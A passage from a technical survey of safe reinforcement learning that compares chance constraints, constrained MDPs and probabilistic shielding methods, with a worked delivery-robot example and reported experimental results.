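The tightened problem may also have no solution when the original one does. Paternain and colleagues guarantee a solution only if some policy has a failure probability of at most δ/n, which is 0.0002 here. If a flood closes the Long route, Medium's failure probability is still well below the original limit of 0.02, but no remaining policy satisfies the tightened limit.

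For tasks without a fixed end, the constraint discounts unsafe steps, and the guarantee covers only the steps up to a chosen T. The discounted expected number of unsafe steps must be at most γ^T δ. At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.018 for T = 100 and 0.00033 for T = 500.

One can avoid the loss by using the extra bit that Schmid and colleagues add to the state, which records whether a run has already failed. If the agent incurs a cost of 1 only when that bit changes, and costs are not discounted, each run's total cost is 0 or 1, so the expected total cost equals the failure probability. The policy may also need to depend on the bit, since the constraint no longer limits its actions once a run has failed. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* also applies its constraints to whole runs, so it lets policies depend on a summary of the run so far.

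### Constraining the probability directly

Chen and colleagues keep the failure probability itself as the constraint. Most training methods adjust a policy's parameters θ in small steps, and for this they need the gradient, which tells them how each parameter affects the quantity of interest. A formula for the gradient of an expected total reward has existed for decades. Chen and colleagues derive one for the probability of a safe run:

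∇Pr(safe run) = E[G × Σ ∇log π(a_t|s_t)]

Here G is 1 if the whole run was safe and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all the steps. The agent makes the actions of safe runs more likely and learns nothing from failed ones, which is a problem if almost every early run fails. A second version replaces G at each step with the product of two factors. The first is the extra bit, which is 1 if the run has been safe so far and 0 otherwise. The second is an estimate of the probability that the rest of the run will be safe. The agent can then also learn from the steps that preceded a failure.

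Their main theorem limits what this can gain over the tightened CMDP. Let V*_safe be the best value under the failure limit, V*_tight the best value under the tightened limit, and λ the multiplier of the tightened problem. If the policy class is rich enough to represent any policy, then

V*_tight ≤ V*_safe ≤ V*_tight + λδ(n − 1)/n

The left-hand inequality holds because every policy that passes the tightened test also stays within the failure limit. For the right-hand inequality, the proof lowers the required safe fraction from 1 − δ/n to 1 − δ. Every policy within the failure limit passes this looser test, and the multiplier bounds the value gained by loosening the test.

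At δ = 0 the two problems are the same. For small δ, the gain the theorem allows may still be large, because λ depends on δ and may be large. In the 100-step version of the delivery problem, λ is 306, so the theorem allows a gain of up to 6.06, while the actual gain is 1.71. The upper bound on V*_safe is then 11.1, which is not useful because no policy has a value above 7.5.

In a navigation task with five obstacles, the researchers trained agents with a range of fixed penalties, on either the average number of unsafe steps or the probability of failure. At the same level of safety, the agents with a penalty on the probability generally had higher returns. They also compared three kinds of training on harder tasks. In the first, a simulated spacecraft had to land without ever exceeding a speed limit. The other two come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks with hazards. The table gives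 the safety they report, with a target of 95% for the spacecraft:

| Task | No constraint | Limit on expected cost | Limit on failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 84.3% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
| Point robot moving to a goal | 80.6% | 89.4% | 94.3% |
| Car moving to a goal | 79.9% | 89.4% | 99.1% |

On the car task, the average return was 14.6 with the probability constraint and 7.9 with the cost limit. On the point task, the returns were 6.8 and 5.6, a negligible difference given standard deviations of about 6.

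These results don't measure how conservative the tightened CMDP is. A policy that met the tightened limit for a 95% target would be safe in at least 95% of runs. On the lander task, the cost-limited policies were safe in only 89%, so either they had a looser limit or training failed to enforce the tightened one. In the two Safety Gym tasks, the methods also used different underlying learning algorithms. The navigation results are better evidence because they compare returns at equal safety.

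### How seven formulations connect

Wachi and colleagues arranged the seven common constraints in a map that shows which of them can be rewritten as others. They call one problem transformable into another if, for every choice of limit in the first, some choice in the second allows exactly the same policies. Two formulations come out as the most general, and both set a separate threshold ξ_t for the cost at each step t. The last column of the table shows which links hold when someone has to fix these thresholds in advance:

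| Constraint | Requirement | Link in the map | Holds with fixed thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected unsafe steps | E[number of unsafe steps] ≤ ξ | special case of expected total cost | yes |
| Expected total cost | E[total cost] ≤ ξ | transformable into expected cost per step | no |
| Failure probability | Pr(any unsafe step) ≤ ξ | expected cost per step is a cautious substitute | yes |
| Expected cost per step | E[cost at step t] ≤ ξ_t for every t | most general of the expected-cost group | |
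| Total cost in every run | total cost ≤ ξ with probability 1 | transformable into cost at every step | no |
| Cost at every step, one threshold | cost ≤ ξ at every step with probability 1 | special case of cost at every step | yes |
| Cost at every step | cost at step t ≤ ξ_t with probability 1 | most general of the probability-1 group | |

The two links that fail both use a remaining budget. If costs are never negative, a total stays within ξ exactly when the cost at each step is no more than what is left of ξ. Wachi and colleagues therefore set the threshold at each step to the remaining budget, or to its expected value for expected total cost. But the remaining budget depends on the costs the policy has already incurred, whereas their definition of the per-step problem treats the thresholds as given numbers.

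Fixed thresholds on the cost of each step cannot accept every policy that stays within a total budget and reject every policy that exceeds it. In a task with two steps and a total budget of 1, one policy spends 1 and then 0, and another spends 0 and then 1. Both stay within the budget, so both thresholds must be at least 1. But then a policy that spends 1 at each step also passes, although its total is 2. The example disproves both links because all its costs are certain.

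The link from failure probability still holds because it is a weaker claim, requiring only that the substitute allow no policies that the original forbids. The substitute meets this requirement if its per-step thresholds add up to ξ, because the union bound then keeps the failure probability below ξ.

This affects the choice of algorithm. Wachi and colleagues consider algorithms for per-step constraints promising, partly because such constraints are easier to handle than cumulative ones. Engineers with a total budget can use such an algorithm if it recalculates the thresholds as the agent uses up the budget, for instance by including the remaining budget in the state. If they instead fix the threshold at 0.5 for every step, they rule out both acceptable policies in the example.

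### When the best policy tosses a coin

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) considers mixtures that draw a deterministic policy at random and follow it for the whole run. It proves that an optimal mixture draws only policies that are themselves optimal at the right multiplier. For the delivery robot at λ = 24.25, Short and Medium tie at 6.77 and Long scores only 5.49, so the optimal mixture never draws Long. The random choice can also come later in the run. For tasks where an agent must reach a target while avoiding bad states, *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (2026) constructs an optimal policy that starts with one rule and switches once, at random, to another.

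One might object that the robot's mixture doesn't really respect a 2% limit. Every run has a 2% probability of crashing before the draw, but a quarter of runs have a 5% probability after it. An operator who sees the robot set off on the Short route knows that this run exceeds the limit and that the Medium route was available.

Whether this matters depends on what the limit is for. In 1,000 deliveries, the mixture causes 20 crashes on average, 12.5 of them on the Short route. A single route with a 2% crash rate would cause the same number on average, so a company that only pays for repairs has no reason to prefer either. A person who has to travel with the robot might well want the limit to apply to the route it actually takes.

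How often the robot draws also matters. If the manufacturer draws once for each robot instead of once for each delivery, the fleet still averages a 2% crash rate, but no single robot has that rate, and a quarter of the customers own a robot that crashes in 5% of deliveries.

The engineers can require the limit to hold after the draw as well. This excludes the Short route, so the best policy always takes Medium, and the value falls by 0.24. The loss is small because Medium is available. Without it, the best mixture would take Short in 40% of runs and Long in the rest, for a value of 6. Requiring the limit to hold after the draw would then leave only Long, with a value of 5.

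The mixture has a second weakness. Its estimated crash probability is exactly at the limit, so it breaks the limit if the risks are even slightly underestimated. If Short's crash probability is really 0.06, the mixture crashes in 2.25% of runs. Medium alone would stay within the limit even if its crash probability were almost twice the estimate.

### Safety while the agent is still learning

A constraint on the final policy does not ensure safety during training. Wachi and colleagues record whether each algorithm in their survey guarantees safety during training, only after convergence (when the policy has stopped changing), or not at all. Algorithms designed to limit the cost at every step usually guarantee safety both during training and after convergence. Of the 18 surveyed algorithms that learn by acting and are designed to limit expected total cost, 12 have no safety guarantee, including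 well-known ones such as constrained policy optimization (CPO). Five guarantee safety only after convergence, and one guarantees it during training as well. Training on stored data avoids the problem because the agent doesn't act while it learns.

The multiplier method can be dangerous during training because the multiplier starts at zero, so the agent at first ignores the constraint. With η = 1, each update based on the Short route raises the robot's multiplier by 0.03, and it takes about 800 updates to reach 24.25. If each update used one real delivery, the robot would crash about 40 times before it had a reason to consider another route. A larger η shortens this phase, but in the theorem of Paternain and colleagues it also means the method may end up further from the optimum. In their navigation experiment, average safety reached the target after roughly 10,000 of the 40,000 training iterations.

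The robot's policy doesn't settle afterwards either. When the multiplier is just below 24.25, the best response is always Short, and when it is just above, the best response is always Medium. Each update with Short raises the multiplier by 0.03 and each update with Medium lowers it by 0.01, so the agent uses Short in about one update in four. Averaged over the updates, this is the optimal mixture, but no single policy is that mixture. Chen and colleagues likewise prove that, in the long run, their algorithm keeps the failure probability *averaged over all the policies tried during training* at or below δ. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment and installs the latest policy may get the one that crashes in 5% of runs.

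Mestres and colleagues, a group at Caltech, published a method in November 2026 that aims to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit. Let F be the failure probability minus δ, so that F is positive when the policy breaks the limit. Before each update, the method takes the direction in which ordinary training would move the parameters and replaces it with the nearest direction u that satisfies

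aF + ∇F·u + (k/2)‖u‖² ≤ 0

where a and k are positive settings. The middle term is the rate at which F changes in direction u. If the policy is within the limit, F is negative, and the update may use up some of the slack. If the policy is over the limit, the update has to reduce F. With exact knowledge of F and its gradient, and small enough steps, a policy that starts safe stays safe.

In practice the agent has to estimate both from test runs. Mestres and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the violation after t updates with step size h satisfies

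F_t ≤ (1 − ah)^t F₀ + [1 − (1 − ah)^t] c, where c = e₁ + e₂²/(2a(k − Lh))

Here e₁ and e₂ bound the errors in the estimates of F and of its gradient, and L measures how quickly the gradient can change. The violation never exceeds c from a safe start and shrinks towards c from an unsafe one. As the number of runs per update grows, the errors shrink until only their bias remains. To compensate for the errors, the method can aim for a limit that is stricter by c. The probability that the bound fails grows in proportion to the number of updates.

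The experiments depart a long way from this theory. The researchers found that using the failure probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse, so they replaced it with a smoothed version of the tightened cost limit, discounted at γ = 0.99. They prove how much discounting weakens the resulting guarantee. For runs as long as theirs, the guarantee is empty because the upper bound on the failure probability exceeds 1. The bound is about 3 for the humanoid (500 steps, δ = 0.1) and above 100 for the drone (1,000 steps, δ = 0.05).

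Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments also violate the theorem's conditions on the number of runs and the step size, that they have no tight estimates of the biases, and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed. For the humanoid, for example, a was 0.00002 and k was 1. With those settings applied to a failure probability, a gradient error of only 0.01 would make c at least 2.5, although no probability can exceed 1. The theorem would require tens of billions of runs per update to reach that accuracy for the squatting policy, which has more than 160,000 parameters, even if no component of the gradient estimates exceeded 1. The training used 4,096 simulated robots at a time.

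The measured results are much better than the theory suggests. In simulation, a Unitree G1 humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl within limits on its posture, such as keeping its base at least 0.4 metres above the ground while squatting. When walking, it broke the limits far less often than a robot trained with PPO, a standard algorithm without constraints, and eventually earned a comparable reward. In the squatting task, the method was safer than CPO and earned more reward. It was also safer than PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which earned a very similar reward. A small Crazyflie drone learned to fly to changing targets among moving obstacles, with a low rate of violations throughout training. Both policies then ran on real robots without further training, and the real drone avoided the obstacles and stayed inside its arena. The paper reports no failure rates for the real robots.

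Ordinary PPO with a fixed penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well on the squatting task if the researchers chose the right penalty. The theory of Lagrange multipliers predicts this, since a constrained problem often has the same solution as an unconstrained one with the right penalty. But the right penalty varied widely between tasks, and the researchers knew of no way to choose it beforehand. On the drone task, raising the penalties made PPO's training unstable.

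## How the criteria relate to shielding

Mestres and colleagues try to keep a policy within its limit by changing how it learns. A shield leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. At every step, it checks the action the agent proposes and substitutes a safer one if the risk is too high. The check relies on a model of the environment rather than knowledge of the agent, so the agent can be a neural network that nobody knows how to interpret.

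### Shields that allow no failures

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues brought shielding to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their "classical" shield is meant for δ = 0. The engineers compute in advance which states have a minimal failure probability, p_min, of 0. The shield then allows an action only if every state it can lead to is one of these. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, restate the two guarantees that make this shield attractive:

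- **Strong safety:** whatever policy the agent proposes, the shielded policy meets the limit.
- **Strong permissiveness:** if a policy already meets the limit, the shield never changes what it does.

The first guarantee holds because the run starts in a state where p_min is 0, and every allowed action keeps it among such states. A bad state has a p_min of 1, so the run never reaches one. The second holds because a policy that never fails can't take an action that might lead to a state with a positive p_min. From there it would fail with positive probability whatever it did next. The shield therefore never blocks such a policy's actions.

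A memoryless check on single steps gives a guarantee for the whole run. Chatterjee and colleagues' algorithm for guaranteed payoffs works in much the same way, but it checks the return the agent can still guarantee.

For the delivery robot, the classical shield allows only the Long route. It would block Medium even if that route crashed only once in a billion runs.

### Comparing an action with the safest one

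Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, designed a shield for environments where some risk is unavoidable. Let p_min(s, a) be the minimal failure probability after action a in state s, which Thomas, Luo and Ma call μ*(s, a). The shield allows the action if

f × p_min(s, a) ≤ p_min(s)

where f is a strictness factor between 0 and 1. At f = 1 only the safest actions pass, at f = 0.5 an action may carry up to twice the minimal risk, and at f = 0 everything passes. (Jansen and colleagues write this factor as δ, so their δ is not an allowed failure probability.) The safest action always passes, so the agent never runs out of options, and the engineers can change f while the agent is running.

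The probabilities come from a model that leaves out whatever affects only the reward. In the arcade game Pac-Man, for example, the model includes the positions of the ghosts but not the remaining pellets. Jansen and colleagues learned how the ghosts move by observing them, combined this with the map, and computed p_min(s, a) for every state and action. In their experiments, the safety model was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full model. Shielded agents in Pac-Man and in a simulated warehouse had fewer safety violations than unshielded ones, performed better, and learned in far fewer episodes.

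The ratio in the test is a problem when the minimal risk is zero, because the right-hand side is then 0 and any risky action fails unless f is also 0. The delivery robot would again be confined to the Long route, even if its operator accepted a crash rate of 0.05. All the models in Heck and colleagues' experiments had a completely safe policy, and this shield allowed no risky choice in any of them.

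The test also doesn't account for risks that the agent has already taken. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the agent makes two choices in a row. Each time, it can move on safely or take an action that fails immediately with probability 0.1. An unavoidable last step also fails with probability 0.1. The minimal failure probability is therefore 0.1 at each choice, and taking one optional risk raises it to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. At f = 0.5, the shield allows both risks because 0.19 is less than twice 0.1. But an agent that takes both fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. With 20 optional risks instead of two, the shield would still allow every one, and an agent that took them all would fail in 89% of runs.

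If the limit in this example is 0.2, the agent may take either risk but not both. The second risk is acceptable only if the agent did not take the first, so no rule based only on the current state can allow exactly the policies that meet the limit.

Heck and colleagues also tested an additive version, which uses the difference between p_min(s, a) and p_min(s) instead of their ratio. In reinforcement learning, the difference between the value of an action and the value of its state is the action's "advantage", so this is a form of advantage-based intervention. It solves the problem with zero, and adding up the differences does give a bound for the whole run:

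Pr(failure within n steps) ≤ p_min(s₀) + E[Σ (p_min(s_t, a_t) − p_min(s_t))]

This is the counterpart, for failures, of Kosoy's identity for lost value. If the shield blocks every action whose difference exceeds η, the failure probability over n steps is at most p_min(s₀) + nη. For a run of 100 steps with a limit of 0.02 and p_min(s₀) = 0, this bound guarantees the limit only if η is at most 0.0002. Like the union bound, a tolerance this small rules out an agent that takes one risk of 0.01 and is careful for the rest of the run.

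The same calculation would work for a value threshold. If no action loses more than η of the optimal value, the total discounted loss is at most η/(1 − γ). A shield that blocked any loss above 1 would stop the delivery robot from taking the Long route, while one that blocked any crash risk above 0.02 would stop it from taking Short. There is little reason to build a shield that limits value loss, though, because anyone who knows the optimal value of every action already knows an optimal policy.

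### Why no shield can keep both guarantees

Heck and colleagues prove that even a shield with a full memory of the run cannot always restore both classical guarantees for a positive limit. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield has both strong safety and strong permissiveness.

The example has two steps. The first leads to a left or a right branch, each with probability 0.5. On either branch, the agent can then choose a safe action or a risky one that is certain to fail. The limit on the failure probability is 0.5, so the agent may take the risky action on only one branch, because taking it on both makes failure certain.

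Suppose some shield has both guarantees, and apply it to the agent that is risky on both branches. There are two cases:

- **The shield changes the agent's choice on the left.** Now consider a second agent that is risky on the left and safe on the right. It meets the limit, so the shield should leave it alone. But in a run that goes left, the shield receives exactly the same information about both agents, so it changes the second agent's choice too. This violates strong permissiveness.
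- **The shield leaves the choice on the left alone.** It must then change the choice on the right, or the shielded policy would always fail. But an agent that is safe on the left and risky on the right also meets the limit, and in a run that goes right it is indistinguishable from the first agent. The shield changes its choice as well, which again violates strong permissiveness.

The example extends to other limits if we add a step before it. For a limit of 0.02, this step could fail immediately with probability 0.01, lead to the example with probability 0.02, and otherwise end the run safely. The whole run then meets its limit exactly when the example meets its limit of 0.5.

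The limit applies to all the runs a policy might produce, but the shield observes only one of them. More computing power or a better model would not help, since the argument already assumes the shield knows every probability exactly. At δ = 0 the unobserved runs don't matter, because a risk on one branch breaks the limit whatever the agent would have done on the other. The theorem also doesn't apply to someone who can inspect the whole policy in advance, since they can compute its failure probability and accept or reject it.

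### Assuming the best or the worst about other branches

A shield that observes one branch has to assume something about the rest. The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent takes the safest action everywhere else. It keeps a running tally of the incurred risk:

r = Σ over steps k so far of Pr(h_k) × [p_min(s_k, d_k) − p_min(s_k)]

Here d_k is the agent's choice at step k, which may be random, h_k is the run up to that step, and Pr(h_k) is the probability that a run begins with h_k. The sum p_min(s₀) + r is an upper bound on the failure probability of a policy that makes the observed choices on this path and the safest ones elsewhere. The shield allows a choice if this sum stays at or below the limit, and otherwise restricts the agent to the safest actions.

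This works well in the example with two successive risks and a limit of 0.2. The first risk adds 0.09 to a p_min of 0.1, which the limit allows. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the sum to 0.271, so the shield blocks it. In the example with two branches, however, each risky action adds 0.5 × 1, which is within the limit, so the shield allows both and the agent always fails. With ten equally likely branches and a limit of 0.1, the shield would allow an action on every branch that is certain to fail, for a total failure probability of 1.

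The pessimistic shield assumes instead that the agent takes the most dangerous action everywhere else. It starts from p_max, the highest failure probability that any policy attains, and lowers this total for each safer choice the agent makes. It lets the agent act freely only after the total has fallen to the limit. With two successive risks, p_max is 0.271. Declining the first risk lowers the total to 0.19, and the agent may then take the second. Taking the first risk and declining the second would also meet the limit, but the shield blocks the first risk. In the example with two branches, the shield blocks both risky actions, so the failure probability is 0 although the limit is 0.5.

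Each shield keeps one of the two strong guarantees and only a weak form of the other. The optimistic shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, and the pessimistic shield always enforces the limit. On safety, the optimistic shield guarantees only that the choices along any single path are consistent with *some* safe policy, which is of little use to an operator worried about crashes.

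A saturated shield is a better compromise. It always enforces the limit, and it could not allow any further policy without breaking the limit. With two branches, a saturated shield can allow the risky action with probability up to p on the left and up to 1 − p on the right. The failure probability is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5. Every p between 0 and 1 gives a different saturated shield, and none of them allows everything that another does. Someone therefore has to choose how to divide the permitted risk between the branches, because the safety limit does not determine the division.

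### Building a shield from recorded runs

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their proof doesn't in general show how to construct one, so they build toward one step by step. The offline shield begins by allowing only the safest actions, then goes through a log of past runs. For each recorded choice, the algorithm computes how high the failure probability could become if the shield also allowed that choice after the same history. If the result is within the limit, the algorithm adds the choice to those the shield allows. The order of the log matters because allowing a risky choice of little value early on may mean that a more useful one later would exceed the limit.

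The "online" version needs no log. It starts with the safest actions and adds the agent's proposals after each episode. It can't add them during the episode, although doing so would avoid blocking an acceptable action the first time the agent proposes it. In the two-branch example, a shield that updated mid-episode would allow the left risk in a run that went left and the right risk in a run that went right, repeating the original mistake.

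The researchers compared the shields on four simulated tasks: a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, two drone deliveries, and power management for a battery-powered device. The table shows results for the smaller drone task, with a limit of 0.2 on the failure probability and a "greedy" agent that ignored safety. Runs lasted 50 steps.

| Shield | Always enforces the limit? | Failure probability | Actions allowed |
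|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | 0.240 | 100% |
| classical | yes | 0.000 | 21% |
| ratio test | no | 0.000 | 21% |
| additive test | no | 0.240 | 100% |
| optimistic | no | 0.242 | 100% |
| pessimistic | yes | 0.000 | 21% |
| online | yes | 0.160 | 54% |
| offline | yes | 0.200 | 66% |
| offline without memory | yes | 0.054 | 24% |

The additive shield left the agent as dangerous as before. But at a limit of 0.05, it allowed only 21% of actions, hardly more than the classical shield. The offline shield used the whole permitted failure probability and allowed three times as many actions as the classical one. The figures for the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields come from simulated runs, so small differences are noise.

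The results were less clear elsewhere. In the larger drone task, the greedy agent failed in 91% of runs without a shield. With the additive shield, it failed in 14% of runs and kept 92% of its actions. With the offline shield, it failed in 20% and kept 74%. The additive shield happened to suit this task, but nobody could have predicted that from the shield's definition.

A "timid" agent on the smaller drone task failed in only 1.4% of runs without any shield, far below the limit of 20%. The offline shield still blocked about 15% of its actions and the online shield 19%. The impossibility theorem does not explain this, because the shield could have allowed everything the agent did if the log had contained every history the agent could produce. With an agent that acted at random, the offline shield was no more permissive than the classical one, probably because random runs seldom repeat. A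 version that uses only the current state, not the history, allowed 81% of that agent's actions, compared with 72%, and kept the failure probability at 0.027.

The share of allowed actions is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because a shield could permit thousands of irrelevant actions and block the one that earns the reward. The experiments don't report returns. The method is fast enough for many uses, since even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions a second. No shield needed more than 500 megabytes of memory.

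### Putting a risk budget into the state

Instead of guessing what the agent would do on other branches, one can make the agent say so in advance. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a number q to the state, which is the failure probability the agent may still use. At the start, q equals the limit δ. At every step the agent chooses an action, or a random mixture of actions, and also assigns a budget q(s′) to each possible next state s′. The shield enforces two conditions:

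- The average of q(s′), weighted by the probability of reaching each s′, must not exceed q.
- No state may receive less than its minimal failure probability, so q(s′) ≥ p_min(s′).

The second condition ensures that the agent can always continue within its budget and that every bad state receives a budget of 1. The first condition prevents the average budget from rising during a run, so it stays at or below δ. Each failed run ends with a budget of 1 and no budget is negative, so at most a fraction δ of runs can fail.

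The shield can track the agent's remaining risk budget instead of its whole history. For example, with two successive risks and a limit of 0.2, an agent that takes the first risk must satisfy 0.1 × 1 + 0.9q′ ≤ 0.2, where q′ is its budget if it survives, so q′ is at most 0.111. The second risk requires a budget of 0.19, so the shield blocks it. An agent that declines the first risk keeps the full 0.2 and may take the second.

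In the example with two branches, the agent must divide its budget before the run reaches either branch. It can choose any division that averages 0.5, such as 1 for the left and 0 for the right, the reverse, or 0.5 for each with a coin toss on whichever branch it reaches. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, which concerns shields for policies that don't take budgets into account. Here the division gives the shield information about what the agent plans to do on the branch it will not visit. However, engineers can't just attach the shield to an existing policy, because they have to train an agent that allocates budgets.

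This approach combines shielding with constrained optimisation. It enforces a failure limit by using a budget to restrict what the agent can do at each step, whereas the multiplier method of the previous section penalises risk. The restricted problem is an ordinary MDP, so any reinforcement learning algorithm can try to solve it, and every policy it tries stays within the limit. The delivery robot crashed about 40 times in its first 800 deliveries under the multiplier method, but a budget of 0.02 would keep the expected number of crashes to at most 16.

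Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that the best policy under the shield is optimal among all policies that meet the limit, if p_min is exact. For the delivery robot with a budget of 0.02, that policy is the mixture of Short and Medium from earlier sections. In larger problems, the engineers can use an upper bound on p_min. The best shielded policy may then be suboptimal, but the gap shrinks to zero as the bound approaches p_min, if some policy's failure probability is strictly below the limit. An underestimate would be dangerous, because the agent could reach a state with less budget than even the safest policy needs. Standard value iteration approaches p_min from below, so the method relies on variants that also compute an upper bound.

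The experiments included grid worlds with bombs or lava, a media streaming task and a Pac-Man game whose safety model had more than 100,000 states. The limits ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. The shielded agent stayed within the limit throughout training in every task, and in the four grid worlds it collected nearly the maximum reward. CPO and PPO with a Lagrange multiplier also seemed to learn the constraint, but neither earned a good reward in every task. The shielded agent learned more slowly than unshielded PPO, particularly where it had to find a bridge across the lava instead of walking straight ahead. The larger state and action spaces may also slow it down, since the agent chooses budgets as well as moves.

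### Limits within limits

A whole-run limit may not protect the people beside the loading ramp in the earlier example well enough. The operator could also require that, with probability at least 0.97, the robot never enters a state from which its policy crashes with probability above 0.1. Neither a single failure limit nor a list of them can express this requirement, because it contains one probability statement inside another.

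*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the budget method to nested requirements of this kind. The requirements are written in a fragment of a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. The state now contains one probability for each such requirement in the formula, plus a record of which statements hold. The agent assigns these probabilities to each possible next state, and the shield removes any random mixture of actions for which they are inconsistent.

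With several conditions, the minimal failure probability of each does not determine which budgets are feasible together. For example, if one action avoids every fire but risks a flood, and another does the reverse, the minimal probability is 0 for each condition, but no policy achieves both. The method therefore uses a set of combinations of failure probabilities for each state, each achievable by some policy. Policies that respect these sets satisfy the whole formula during and after training, and the algorithm still looks for the best of them. Calculating the sets requires the transition probabilities, so the extension makes the criterion more expressive but no easier to apply in an unknown environment.

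### Shielding without a model

ProSh, which Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025), in *PROSH*, introduced for unknown environments, replaces the model with a learned critic. The critic estimates the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve after each action. Unlike the safety critics described earlier, it doesn't impose a fixed cutoff. The agent proposes a random mixture of actions with a budget for each, and the shield raises any budget that is below the critic's estimate. It then compares the average, t, with the budget that remains, x. If t is too high, the shield mixes in the safest action with probability

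λ = (t − x)/(t − t_b)

where t_b is the expected cost of that action. (In the full method, t and t_b are discounted by one step.) The average cost of the new mixture is exactly x. If the delivery robot proposes the Short route with a budget of 0.02, then t is 0.05, t_b is 0 and λ is 0.6. The shield sends it along the Long route in 60% of runs, for a value of 6. An agent that learns to propose the right mixture of Short and Medium gets 6.77 without any correction.

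ProSh limits the expected discounted cost of a run, as a CMDP does, and not the probability of failure. All the earlier warnings about average costs and discounting therefore apply. The guarantee also depends on the critic. If its largest error over all states and actions is Δ, the expected cost is at most

x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

where x₀ is the initial budget and γ is the discount factor for costs. At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.05 allows an excess of 10, which was the entire cost limit in four of the six experiments. To keep the excess below 0.01, the critic would have to be accurate to 0.00005 everywhere. The bound does show that the guarantee improves with the critic, but at the start of training, when the critic knows little, it promises almost nothing.

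Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove near-optimality only for deterministic environments. When an action can lead to several states, ProSh gives each state a budget equal to its minimal expected cost plus the same surplus, so the agent can't save its budget for the branch where risk earns the most. Suppose that, in the two-branch example, the risky action earns 10 on the left and 1 on the right, and the safe action earns nothing. Taking the risky action only on the left would use the whole budget and earn 5 on average. ProSh gives both branches a budget of 0.5, so the agent can take each risky action only half the time and earns 2.75 on average. They suggest that a later version could learn where the risk is worth taking.

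In tests on six simulated robot tasks, ProSh kept the average cost below the limit throughout training for a running and a hopping robot. In two tasks where a robot had to circle inside a boundary, it did so after a few initial steps. In the two harder tasks, which had a goal and hazards, ProSh's cost was on average near or below the limit, with some violations, and it got less reward than CPO, which broke the limit more often. PPO-Saute, an earlier method that also tracks a budget, stayed within the limit in all six tasks but got almost no reward in the two with hazards. These results come from only three training runs per task.

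Another way to deal with an unknown environment is to start from a controller known to be safe in some region. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, assume engineers have such a backup controller and a region in which it can keep the system forever. Their shield learns a statistical model of the dynamics that also estimates its own uncertainty. Before each step, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took its proposed action and the backup controller then took over. It allows the action if the probability of returning safely to the region within N steps is at least 1 − ε_t.

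By the union bound, the tolerances ε_t must add up to the allowed failure probability, so a limit of 0.01 over 1,000 steps would give a constant tolerance of 0.00001. The guarantee also covers training, once the learned model is well calibrated. But to keep the predictions fast, Goodall and Belardinelli approximate each predicted distribution by a normal one. With such small tolerances, the result depends on the far tails of the distribution, where this approximation is hardest to trust.

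### When the model is wrong

All the exact guarantees in this section hold only within a model, and Jansen and colleagues state that the validity of their results depends on the model's quality. The classical shield depends on the model least, because it uses only which transitions are possible. The other shields also use the transition probabilities, and small errors in these accumulate. If the predicted probability of any event at the next step can be wrong by up to e, then the failure probability over n steps can be wrong by up to ne. An error of 0.001 per step over 100 steps could turn a certified limit of 0.02 into a failure rate of 0.12. Engineers who can bound e can subtract ne from the allowed failure probability at the start, but in this example ne is 0.1, which already exceeds the limit.

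The behaviour of other agents is often the most uncertain part of a model. Jansen and colleagues assume that a ghost or a vehicle behaves the same way whenever the robot is in the same general direction and distance. People in a warehouse may be less consistent. If they learn that the robot always stops for them, they may start to step in front of it, and a model fitted to their earlier behaviour will underestimate the risk.

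Hamel-De le Court and colleagues acknowledge that failures can still occur before the shield exists, while engineers collect data for the model and estimate the minimal failure probabilities. Their method avoids these failures only if a safe exploration policy is already available.

The agent and its shield together form a policy, so engineers can test them by counting failures in fresh runs, without trusting the model. The 299-run test from earlier applies unchanged, as long as the shield stays fixed during the test. The test doesn't measure how safe the agent is without the shield. An agent that has always trained behind a shield may never have experienced the consequences of the blocked actions, and may take those actions as soon as someone removes the shield.
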